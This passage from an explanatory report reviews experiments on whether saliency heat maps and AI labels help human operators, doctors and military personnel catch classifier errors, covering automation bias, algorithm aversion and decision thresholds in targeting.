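Supporters of maps can reply that an incomplete explanation can still be useful. If odd colouring makes an operator order another pass by the drone, and the new picture shows a farm lorry, the map was useful even though it didn't show that the object was a lorry. This is compatible with Fok and Weld's view that an explanation should help a person verify the answer, as long as the operator actually makes the check.

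How useful such a prompt is depends on how often it appears with right and wrong labels. In another invented example, an AI produces 900 right labels and 100 wrong ones. The map shows colour on the background for 5% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones. An operator who checks every label with this warning checks 85 labels, 40 of which are wrong. This is an efficient use of time, since 85 random checks would find only about eight or nine errors.

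The other 915 labels have no warning, and 60 of them are wrong. A map without a warning lowers the chance of an error only from 10% to about 6.6%. If the operator treats the missing warning as clearance and accepts all 915, the operator catches 40 of the 100 errors. The operator in the earlier example of 100 identifications caught the same proportion with the label alone. The map improves on that only if the operator keeps examining the labels without warnings.

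The percentages would have to come from tests in conditions similar to actual use. The warning would be almost useless for a radar classifier that relies on the background for most of its correct labels. The operator also needs something new to check against, such as a recent image, another sensor or the date of the record. Looking again at the same blurred picture is unlikely to show whether the cargo bed has a gun on it.

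Checks also take time, and someone must have the authority to delay the decision. At five minutes each, the 85 checks would take just over seven hours. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision, and warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

The reporting on Minab suggests that even an explicit prompt can fail under these conditions. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that CNN's sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that information on Iranian targets needed re-verification. Commanders reportedly set the alerts aside. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said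 the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

The Pentagon has not confirmed this account. If it is accurate, the commanders had a clearer warning than any heat map could provide, because an alert that a record is out of date needs no interpretation.

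## Whether people catch more AI errors when they see a map

People can miss a warning in a heat map, so its value depends on how they respond to it. Müller reviewed 68 user studies, nearly all of them experiments, that measured how well people performed image tasks with saliency maps. In 47 of them, researchers compared performance with and without a map. Of these 47, 55.3% found some benefit, 29.8% found some cost and 70.2% found some result where the map made no detectable difference. These percentages overlap because some studies found more than one kind of result.

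The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several outcomes. Of the 47 studies, 26 found a benefit, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect, which makes 73 entries. A study would count in all three groups if its map helped people when the AI's label was wrong, hurt them when it was right and left their speed unchanged.

Müller therefore warns against reading the figures as a score, so 55.3% doesn't mean that a map is more likely than not to help. The figures show only that an outcome occurred somewhere in a study, not how large or consistent it was. A study with a large overall benefit and a harmful effect in one condition counts equally towards both groups. Some of the effects may also be due to chance, since only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance, and she set no minimum standard of quality.

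Most participants were lay people, and most of the images were everyday photographs. Domain experts took part in only 8.8% of the studies. The only clearly military images were sonar pictures of mines, and maps did not make experts more accurate on those. Müller could not examine the effect of time pressure.

### What kind of task the operator has

A map's effect depended mainly on the task. In AI-focused tasks, maps tended to help more when the AI was wrong, but in image-focused tasks they helped only when the AI was right.

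Müller considers this plausible because people need different things from the map in the two kinds of task. Someone checking the AI wants to notice when it does something odd, and colour in a strange place can show this. Someone classifying the image wants to know which features to look at, and the map for a correct label is more likely to point to them. She also cites Yang and colleagues' suggestion that people expect an AI to find a picture easy if they do. A map can correct that expectation by showing that the AI has gone wrong on a simple picture.

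Few studies support the image-focused half of the pattern. One involved medical experts. In the others, novices learned to tell similar categories apart, such as species of bird or types of leaf. Some novices used the maps as feedback during training and did better in a later test. Maps may therefore be useful for training operators, but this is weak evidence about whether a map on the screen helps an operator judge a new vehicle.

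An operator's decision does not fit neatly into either of Müller's two groups, AI-focused and image-focused, and she admits that the line between them is thin. In an experiment by Maehigashi and colleagues, people accepted or rejected an AI's prediction about a picture, and she classed this as AI-focused. In another experiment, people decided whether a word matched a piece of a picture, and she classed this as image-focused, although she describes the two tasks as structurally identical. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, also asked people to accept or reject an AI's labels, but her tables list the experiment as image-focused.

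The operator's decision is best treated as image-focused because the right answer depends on what the object is. If Müller's pattern holds, a map should mainly keep operators from rejecting correct labels and do little to stop them from accepting wrong ones.

The outlook would not be much better if the decision were classed as AI-focused. The strongest results for AI-focused decisions come from people looking for a fault in a classifier rather than judging a single label. Müller lists five publications that measured agreement with an AI's predictions, and cites three of them as evidence that maps can make people agree with the AI more without making them more accurate.

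### Finding a fault in the classifier

The best-known evidence of a benefit comes from an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

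Participants in the LIME study saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Two were wrong, for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing explanations, more than a third of the participants trusted the classifier, and a little under half mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, their trust dropped substantially and more of them recognised that the classifier was using snow.

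The sample was small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. All participants saw the predictions first and the explanations afterwards, so a second look at the pictures may have contributed to the change. The fault was also easy to show on a map, because snow is visible, lies outside the animal and accounted for both mistakes.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger and better controlled version. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants studied example images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for new images without a map. While studying, one group saw maps, another saw none, and a third saw maps that marked whatever stood out in the picture and contained no information about the classifier.

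Colin and colleagues measured a map's usefulness by dividing one group's accuracy by the other's:

Utility = P(correct after studying with maps) / P(correct after studying without maps)

A value above 1 means the maps helped. The table gives the average accuracy over the experiment's three sessions, calculated from the published scores.

| Images | No map | Map unrelated to the classifier | Grad-CAM | Utility of Grad-CAM |
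|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% | 1.34 |
| Leaves of similar plants | 75.2% | 76.7% | 82.6% | 1.10 |
| Photographs the AI often got wrong | 59.9% | 56.1% | 53.7% | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points with the huskies and wolves. The unrelated maps did not help, so the benefit came from information about the classifier, not simply from seeing a coloured picture. The gain was smaller with the leaves, where the maps helped people learn a strategy that the classifier was using successfully.

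The third set came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the classifier had misclassified half of the set's images. On these images, people who had studied with Grad-CAM did slightly worse than those without maps. Müller gives the example of an AI that confused two similar species of fox. The maps looked almost the same whether the answer was right or wrong, so people could not use them to learn when the AI would fail. Mistaking a truck for a tank is closer to the fox example than to the husky in snow.

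Even the husky result does not show that people identified animals better, because participants were scored on predicting the classifier's answer. A participant who had learned the classifier's rule scored a point by predicting "wolf" for a husky in snow, but an operator who identified the husky as a wolf would be repeating the AI's mistake.

Colin and colleagues also found that none of the standard faithfulness scores predicted whether a map would help people. A buyer who chooses the map with the best deletion-test score may therefore not get the most useful one.

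In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether maps reveal faulty classifiers by asking participants how strongly they would recommend an AI for sale. According to Müller, maps made participants less likely to recommend a biased AI and more likely to recommend a normal one. But they still did not reject the biased AI outright.

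The benefit also depended on what was wrong with the classifier. Maps helped when it relied on a misleading cue in the image, but not when its training labels were wrong, when someone had reset its weights or when the images were unlike its training data. In those cases, people tended to ignore the map and judge by the classifier's label. Images unlike the training data are a particular concern for an armed force that moves from a desert to a snowy region.

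Adebayo and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion than these results alone suggest. They found the explanations ineffective when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some maps also pointed to a misleading cue the classifier had not used. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic about unknown cues and proposes a metric for comparing how well explanation methods reveal them. A good score would show that the explanations contain the information, but people might still miss it.

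### Accepting or rejecting a single label

The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is much closer to an operator's task. Participants saw a photograph, the AI's label and its confidence score, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw a heat map. A military buyer needs this comparison because everyone had the label and only the map differed. However, the images were everyday photographs or pictures of dogs, and the experiment did not test time pressure.

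The main study had 320 lay participants, at least 30 per display type, who each answered 30 scored questions. Before every question, they read a short definition of the label and saw three example pictures, which is more help than a hurried operator would usually get.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions, everyday photographs | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence score | 72.4% | 61.7% |
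| The same with Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| The same with extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| The same with a map of the most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |

Extremal perturbation looks for the small part of an image that most raises the score for the label. With dogs, people did significantly worse with this map than with the label and score alone. None of the other maps made a significant difference, and Grad-CAM's effects of 0.2 and −1.1 points are close to zero.

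These averages come from an unusual mixture of images. The AI was right about a third of them and made ordinary mistakes on another third, and the researchers had slightly altered the rest to make it fail. To estimate performance in normal use, Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the others by how often each type occurs. By this estimate, the AI alone was right on 80.8% of everyday photographs. People who saw its label and score were right on 84.8%, and people who also saw a heat map were right on up to 88.8%.

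Part of the four-point gain with maps may come from people accepting more labels, which Nguyen and colleagues observed with most of their explanations. Accuracy can rise that way without people catching more errors, as in the invented example of 100 identifications. But greater acceptance cannot account for the whole gain, because people who saw the map of the most conspicuous object rejected labels more often and still did at least six points better than the AI alone. That map contained no information about the classifier, so its benefit did not come from explaining the AI's reasoning.

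With or without a heat map, people identified dog breeds less accurately than the AI alone, which was right 81.1% of the time. Most lay people cannot tell similar breeds apart, and they do not learn how from a heat map. On the altered dog pictures, the maps tended to make people agree with the AI's wrong labels. The map's colour usually covered a broad part of the dog's body without picking out a feature that would identify the breed.

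Knowing how the maps work did not obviously help either. Five machine-learning researchers who used Grad-CAM on everyday photographs were right 68.0% of the time. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the study had no comparison group of experts working without a map.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) looked more directly at whether maps for right and wrong labels affect people differently. Its 19 small studies covered Grad-CAM and three other methods, with 950 participants in total. In one task, people saw a picture with a map and said how confident they were that the AI was right. The researchers hid the category names so that participants had to judge by the explanation.

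With Grad-CAM maps of birds, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. With everyday photographs, they believed 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the incorrect ones. On the d′ scale, where 0 means people cannot tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, these averages correspond to about 0.15 for the birds and 0.42 for the photographs.

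Such a small difference would be of little use to an operator. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and an operator believes its labels at the rates from the bird study. About 90.7% of the labels the operator believed would be right, compared with 90% if the operator accepted every label.

A second task showed four maps for the same picture, each for a different category, and people had to choose the correct one. Such a comparison should help, according to Fok and Weld's maze argument. With birds, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the AI's answer was right. When the AI was wrong, which is when an operator would most need help, they chose correctly 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

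Kim and colleagues had no group without maps, because people shown a picture with neither a map nor a category name would have had nothing to judge. Their experiment therefore cannot show that maps raised trust. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises HIVE for asking people to give fine-grained ratings of vague concepts. This criticism is mostly about methods other than heat maps, and the four-way choice avoids the problem because each answer is either right or wrong.

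Participants liked the explanations more than their results justified. They said they would prefer an AI without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones such as self-driving cars. They rated their understanding of the explanations lower after they learned their scores. An armed force that relies on operators' opinions of a display could easily buy maps that don't improve operators' decisions.

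### Doctors and other experts

Operators know military vehicles better than most people know dog breeds, so studies of experts are more relevant to them. Medicine has the most such studies, and the ones on medical images that Müller reviewed usually found no benefit over a display without an explanation. In one, by Sayres and colleagues, maps helped doctors only when the AI was correct and the disease was present. On images of healthy patients, the maps led some doctors to diagnose a disease that was not there, which in targeting would be equivalent to seeing a weapon on an ordinary lorry.

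In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a systematically biased AI, with or without heat maps. The maps did not reliably protect the clinicians from the AI's errors.

The most complete recent survey is by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. They searched the literature up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Heat maps and similar explanations were often associated with better clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effects on decisions and automation bias were less clear.

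Ud Din and colleagues call this body of research "methodologically fragile". They treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, even if it is well designed, because one person's habits can sway the result. This research is still better evidence on expert opinion than was available when Müller searched the literature in February 2024, but it does not overturn her conclusions.

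One experiment separates the effect of the AI's answer from that of the map. The 35 participating neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with the answer and a map. The answer accounts for 5.2 percentage points of the 6.0-point gain, and the map for 0.8.

Doctors' opinions can also be a poor guide to an explanation's effect. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. An AI's suggestion changed what they prescribed, but adding an explanation had no further effect. The doctors' opinions of how useful the explanation was were unrelated to whether it had influenced them. The explanation was a simple list of important factors, not a heat map.

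*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the AI's advice was correct in every case, so anything that made doctors agree with it more often would also make them more accurate. The result is evidence that explanations can reduce underreliance, but it does not show whether doctors would have caught a mistake.

Newer research outside medicine also suggests that expertise only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong label. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors' and lay people's decisions about tutoring, using text instead of images. When the AI was wrong and showed only its label, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the lay people 75.5%. Participants who received no AI suggestion made significantly fewer of these mistakes. Highlighting the relevant words, the closest equivalent to a heat map, had no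 notable effect on overreliance.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results on 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's answers clearly helped people on the 46 questions it got right, but produced no meaningful gain on the 76 it got wrong, where people adopted its answer more often than not. Participants saw no heat maps, so the AI's answer alone was enough to cause overreliance. A map on an operator's display would have to counteract that influence, and the image studies provide little evidence that it does.

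### How people read a map

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* describes three steps in reading a map. The viewer first looks for important features in the picture, such as a dog's head and legs, and for the areas that the map highlights. The viewer then compares the two and finally decides what the AI is likely to have done. If the map highlights the places where the viewer would have looked, the AI's reasoning seems sensible.

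The second step can mislead. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a beagle "grass", but its map highlights the dog. Someone who sees the map without the label will probably expect the label to be "beagle". A targeting operator does see the label, but the same comparison could make "tank" seem better supported whenever the map highlights the vehicle.

In the same paper's experiment, people judged how well Grad-CAM maps matched objects. They were more willing to accept maps that spread beyond the object than maps that covered only part of it. They were also more willing to accept maps with a sharp division between high and low values. A coarse map that spreads over a whole truck could therefore look better to an operator than one that marks only the gun mount, even though the gun mount is what the operator needs to see.

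Several results fit the idea that people treat colour on the object as evidence that the label is right. Müller reports that Ray and colleagues found people tended to infer that an AI was correct when its map highlighted informative areas. Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed maps could make people agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. But Nguyen and colleagues observed that heat maps often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong.

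Other results suggest that the position of the colour matters less. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and how accurately its map located the object. In a study by Chu and colleagues, people estimated ages from photographs of faces about as accurately with distorted maps as with normal ones. In these cases, people may have responded more to the presence of an explanation than to its content.

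This disagreement matters for an operator whose map colours the ground beside a vehicle. The misplaced colour might at least make them suspicious if people respond to its position, but it could reassure them if people respond mainly to the presence of a map.

A map's effect probably depends on whether the task requires people to find something. When people estimate age, a map can show them where to look on a face, but not how many years a wrinkle adds. But in a quality-control experiment with simulated explanations, Müller and her colleagues found that people looking for faults did worse with misplaced highlights than with none. Chess players also tended to miss important pieces that a map had left unmarked. An operator searching an image could likewise miss a weapon that the map fails to mark.

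Maps can also distort how people use confidence scores. Cau and colleagues found that people with maps agreed more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones. An operator who did this would lose some of the benefit of a well-calibrated score.

People can also reason badly with explanations that they do study. In *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 20 students thought aloud while predicting an AI's decisions about items such as wines. Bars showed how much each measurement, such as alcohol or acidity, had mattered. Some students learned patterns in the bars and ignored the measurements themselves, a flawed strategy because a measurement's effect depends on its value. Others became confused and stopped using the bars. The data were numbers in a table, not images, but an operator could similarly learn what a "normal" map looks like and stop examining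 the vehicle.

### How few papers test people

Most research on explainable AI includes no test with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested such a test. They read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had actually run one.

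The true share is probably higher. The 253 would not include a paper that ran a user study but did not use the expected words for it in the title or abstract. The total also includes papers that use the vocabulary of explainability but may have had no new method to test. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, by Nauta and colleagues, found that about one in five evaluated its method with users. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have run tests with people.

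Many of the existing tests are weak. Some measured only whether participants found the AI explainable, or compared the new explanation with one that was obviously worse. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students to test tools meant for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts.

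## Experiments with military images and personnel

The experiment closest to a targeting operator's job involved sonar operators who hunt for naval mines. They classified objects in images from synthetic aperture sonar, which combines the echoes of many sound pulses into a detailed picture of the seabed. According to *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024), people in mine warfare still hardly accept automatic target recognition (ATR), although it performs almost as well as human experts. The French researchers who ran the study wanted to know whether heat maps would help.

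### Heat maps for mine hunters

The researchers first applied several explanation methods to convolutional networks that classify sonar images, and compared the resulting heat maps. Operators then classified images with no help, with the ATR's classification, or with both its classification and a heat map. Comparing the last two conditions shows what the heat map adds.

The maps slowed the operators down and did not improve their classifications. Half of the operators still thought the maps were somewhat useful.

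The longer response times suggest that the operators did examine the maps, so the lack of improvement is probably not because they ignored them. The delay could matter in practice. If a map added two seconds to a ten-second decision, an operator would get through 300 images an hour instead of 360. The researchers recorded response times but didn't limit them, so the results don't show how the maps would affect operators under a deadline.

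An earlier account of the work, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, lists the measures as the probability of classification, the probability of false alarm and the time taken. The first two compare the operator's answer only with what was on the seabed, so they can miss a change in how much the operator relies on the AI.

The abstracts of both papers give the direction of each result but not its size or the number of operators. "No improvement" could mean that the maps had no effect, or that they had an effect too small to detect with a small group of operators.

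The approval of half the operators is also weak evidence that the maps were useful, because people's opinions of an explanation often differ from its effect on their decisions. People can sometimes be reluctant to use a system that helps them. In a study from the National Intelligence University (2023), which trains US intelligence staff, experienced professionals were more accurate with an AI that offered more explainable recommendations, but people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. The AI in that study recommended settings for a user interface, not targets, so the study provides little evidence about heat maps on images.

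A navy might still want maps to make ATR more acceptable to its operators. Based on the sonar results, though, the maps would slow the operators' work without improving classification.

### Soldiers who can see the target

Other military experiments tested AI location cues, labels or advice without a saliency map. They are still useful because a saliency map always comes with an AI output, and the map's effect depends on how the operator already responds to that output.

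The simplest cue marks where something is. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), researchers from the US Army, Tufts University and the engineering company Draper put 40 active-duty soldiers at a checkpoint in virtual reality. A virtual soldier walked towards them among civilians. The participants had to decide from his camouflage pattern whether he was a friend or an enemy, then let him pass or shoot him.

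The researchers made this harder by blending the friendly and enemy patterns. Some uniforms had a pure pattern, others had 65% of the correct one, and the hardest had only 51%. The participants did the task three times, once with a yellow box around the approaching soldier, once with a yellow glow around him, and once with no cue. The simulated AI also made mistakes. Three or four civilians in view usually had a box or a glow as well, and the participants knew they should ignore these.

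Participants misidentified the soldier 6.6% of the time when the pattern was pure, 12.2% at a 65% share and 50%, no better than guessing, at a 51% share. The type of cue had no overall effect on these errors. This fits Müller's argument about the information a task requires, because the cue showed where the soldier was, but participants needed to know which side he was on.

Participants responded later with the boxes, letting the soldier come within 25.0 metres on average before deciding, compared with 27.7 metres without a cue and 27.3 metres with the glow. At the speeds in the simulation, the difference is less than a second. The glow looks more like a heat map than the box does, but it did not show how a classifier had worked, and the soldiers had a worse experience using it.

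The participants were also biased towards shooting. They misidentified 31% of friendly soldiers but 15% of enemies. A display that draws attention to a person without helping to identify them does not correct this bias.

### Labels on a live scene

A cue can also name what it marks. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested such cues in 2024 with 81 Australian officer cadets. Each cadet played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on foot, and watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds each. In some scenes a person came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera, and in others a person walked past with a gun or a phone. The cadet could click a mouse to shoot or let the clip run out. The rules allowed shooting only after a positive identification of hostile intent.

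Some clips had boxes with labels that imitated the output of Athena AI, a real military product. The labels were correct in some of these clips and incorrect in others. The remaining clips had no labels. The cadets saw no heat maps. They had to act before each clip ended, but the researchers did not compare shorter and longer time limits.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly. What the person was carrying mattered far more in the cabin scenes. Dobos and colleagues publish the coefficients of their statistical model, which allow a rough estimate of how large this effect was. If the model is an ordinary logistic one, the probability of a correct decision is:

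p = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

For the sharper videos of the cabin scene, x is 0.84 + 1.72 = 2.56 when the person has a rifle and 0.84 − 1.72 = −0.88 when the person has a camera. Averaged over the different clothes and labels, the cadets would have been right about 93% of the time with the rifle but only 29% with the camera, so they would have shot most of the people carrying a camera. In the blurrier videos, the estimate for the camera falls to 14%.

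A correct label could therefore have prevented many mistakes in the cabin scene, if the cadets had used it. In the other scene, they were right about 95% of the time, so labels could not have improved their accuracy much.

Dobos and colleagues suggest two reasons why the labels had so little influence. The briefing warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. People also tend to trust what they see over information from an unfamiliar system. The estimates for the camera support this second explanation, because they suggest that the cadets trusted their eyes even when what they saw was misleading.

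This result does not rule out an effect of labels. For the sharper cabin videos, the coefficient for correct labels is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.41 to 0.41. If a cadet would otherwise be right 70% of the time, the data are compatible with a correct label changing that figure to anything from 61% to 78%. A drop to 61% or a rise to 78% would matter to a military buyer.

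### Advice on aircraft

The most direct test of automation bias in future officers is *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). It asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The answer depended on the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets identified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds per image and some of these features partly or fully hidden.

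In most rounds, the cadets answered first and then received advice, which they could follow or ignore. It came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the cadets learned whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong. The experiment used military targets and a short time limit but no heat map. It usefully recorded what the cadets thought before the advice influenced them.

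Horowitz and Kahn had already run the experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They expected people with the least knowledge of AI to distrust it most, people with a little knowledge to trust it too much, and people with more knowledge to judge better when to rely on it. Kahn and colleagues report a pattern of this kind in the results. For comparison with the cadets, they selected 702 participants who had attended university and were no older than 25.

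The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for differences such as age, AI knowledge and practice scores, they estimate that wrong AI advice led the cadets to change their answer 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap.

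Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The two groups differed in other ways. The cadets were American and took part three years later, after AI tools had become much more common. They also did better in practice, getting 77% correct against 52% for the civilians, who were barely better than chance. The adjustment for practice scores makes skill a less likely explanation, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

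The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after advice from a well-tested source as after advice from one still being tested. Whether the source was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be ordinary willingness to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4% of cases and the civilians in 45.1%. This probably doesn't mean that both groups rejected good advice almost half the time. The cadets' figure is based on 516 cases, and the experiment should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9), so the 516 seem to include nearly all of them. In many of these rounds, the cadet would already have been right and the AI would have agreed.

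A cadet in that position had no reason to change the answer, but the calculation appears to count keeping it as a failure to follow correct advice. If the AI was right half the time and the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, such rounds would make up about 38 of the 44 percentage points. It is therefore unclear how often cadets rejected correct advice that contradicted their first answers.

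The same problem affects the automation bias figures of 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians, which also seem to be percentages of all easier AI rounds. The adjusted figures of 8.3% and 18.2% are more informative because they include only rounds with wrong advice, but they still miss some overreliance. The measure counts only switched answers, so it leaves out cases where a cadet's first answer was wrong and the cadet kept it after the AI agreed.

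Underreliance, or rejecting correct output, can be as deadly as accepting incorrect output. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

### Approving a strike on someone else's information

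A much larger study found that soldiers were more reluctant to act on information from an AI than from a human. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The researchers built a replica of a real AI decision-support system for targeting, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler write in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* that the plan was for personnel to assess target intelligence from either an AI or human analysts in simulated scenarios.

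Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The difference was clearest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

Adding "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion, according to the abstract. Shereshevsky describes these features as more detailed information and says they removed the gap between the AI and the human officers. A commenter on the Schneier post describes them as three points of source data behind each recommendation. None of these descriptions includes a saliency map, and evidence about where a recommendation came from is very different from a picture of which pixels influenced a classifier.

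The study reported whether participants approved strikes, but not whether those decisions were correct. If people approve more strikes after seeing an explanation, it may have helped them recognise good recommendations or made bad ones more persuasive. According to the abstract, the features promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", which would be a benefit. But showing that the features improved decisions would require scenarios with known right answers.

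The comparison with human officers also does not rule out overreliance on the AI. In a hypothetical case, 60 of every 100 recommendations from either source deserve approval, and soldiers approve 90 from the human officers and 80 from the AI. The soldiers are averse to the AI but still approve at least 20 of its recommendations that they should reject. An explanation that raised AI approvals to 90 would add ten approvals, all of which could be mistakes.

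### Why aversion and deference can both occur

Other experiments have found that people trust AI too much. In one, reported by Lab Manager, people saw images of targets and then had to remember whether a particular target was a friend or an enemy. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed without showing a heat map, and they had two chances to confirm or change their choice.

This result doesn't contradict the Australian one, because the participants here had much less evidence to weigh against the AI's answer. They had only a shaky memory of the image when the robot spoke, while the Australian cadets could watch the person on the screen until they decided.

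A simple calculation shows how much this matters. In a choice between two labels, let s be the probability that the person's own answer is right and q the probability that the AI's answer is right. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the probability that the person is right is:

P = s(1 − q) / [s(1 − q) + (1 − s)q]

When an AI that is right 80% of the time disagrees with a person who is 95% sure, the person has an 83% chance of being right and should keep their answer. A person who is 60% sure has only a 27% chance and should switch. Both people trust the AI equally, but the first appears to resist it and the second appears to defer to it. Both are reasoning correctly, although the first will sometimes reject a right label and the second will sometimes accept a wrong one.

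People act on how sure they feel, which may differ from how often they are right. The Australian cadets seem to have been confident but wrong about the camera. Even people who judge the AI's reliability correctly will reject too much of its advice if they are overconfident and accept too much if they are underconfident.

The stakes can have a similar effect on approvals. A commander who weighs benefits against harms should approve a strike only if the probability that the target is valid exceeds:

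C / (B + C)

Here B is the benefit of hitting a valid target and C is the harm of hitting an invalid one. The threshold is 50% if the two are equal and 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit. Suppose a commander thinks a human officer's information is 92% reliable and an AI's 85%. The commander would approve both strikes at the 50% threshold, but only the strike based on the human's information at the 90% threshold. A small difference in trust that has no visible effect when little is at stake can therefore look like strong aversion to AI when many civilians are at risk, which is the pattern Shereshevsky reports.

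Approving a strike also differs from labelling an aircraft "friend" or "enemy", which were equally easy answers in the West Point task. A commander who has doubts about a strike can decline and wait, so distrust of the AI leads to fewer approvals when doing nothing is acceptable. But someone who must give an answer and has little other evidence may have no better guess than the AI's label.

The timing of the AI's answer may also matter. The West Point cadets and the people advised by the robot gave their own answers before receiving the AI's, whereas an operator using a system like Maven sees the box and label immediately. People may defend an answer they have already given, so these experiments could understate how strongly a label influences someone who sees it before deciding.

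Because of these differences, a heat map that makes people more accepting of AI recommendations could help a sceptical commander who rejects good ones, but worsen the judgement of an operator with a blurred image who already accepts nearly everything. Any test would need to account for the operator's starting level of trust and ability to check the label.

### How realistic and how large the experiments were

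None of these experiments reproduces an operator's whole job. The sonar study is the most relevant because it used heat maps, military images and operators. *Black Box Warfare* used serving personnel and a replica of a real system, but its participants judged intelligence about proposed strikes rather than a vehicle in an image. The cadets in Australia and at West Point had military training but were not experienced image analysts. At West Point, 236 of the 529 cadets invited took part for a tiny amount of course credit, and the volunteers may have been unusually interested in the subject.

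The AI in the West Point experiment also had an unrealistic error rate, giving wrong advice about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen hundreds of correct labels in a row may therefore be less alert to the next wrong one than the cadets were.

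Kahn and colleagues also point out that they tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. They did not test errors of omission, in which people miss something, such as a launcher, because the AI did not flag it.

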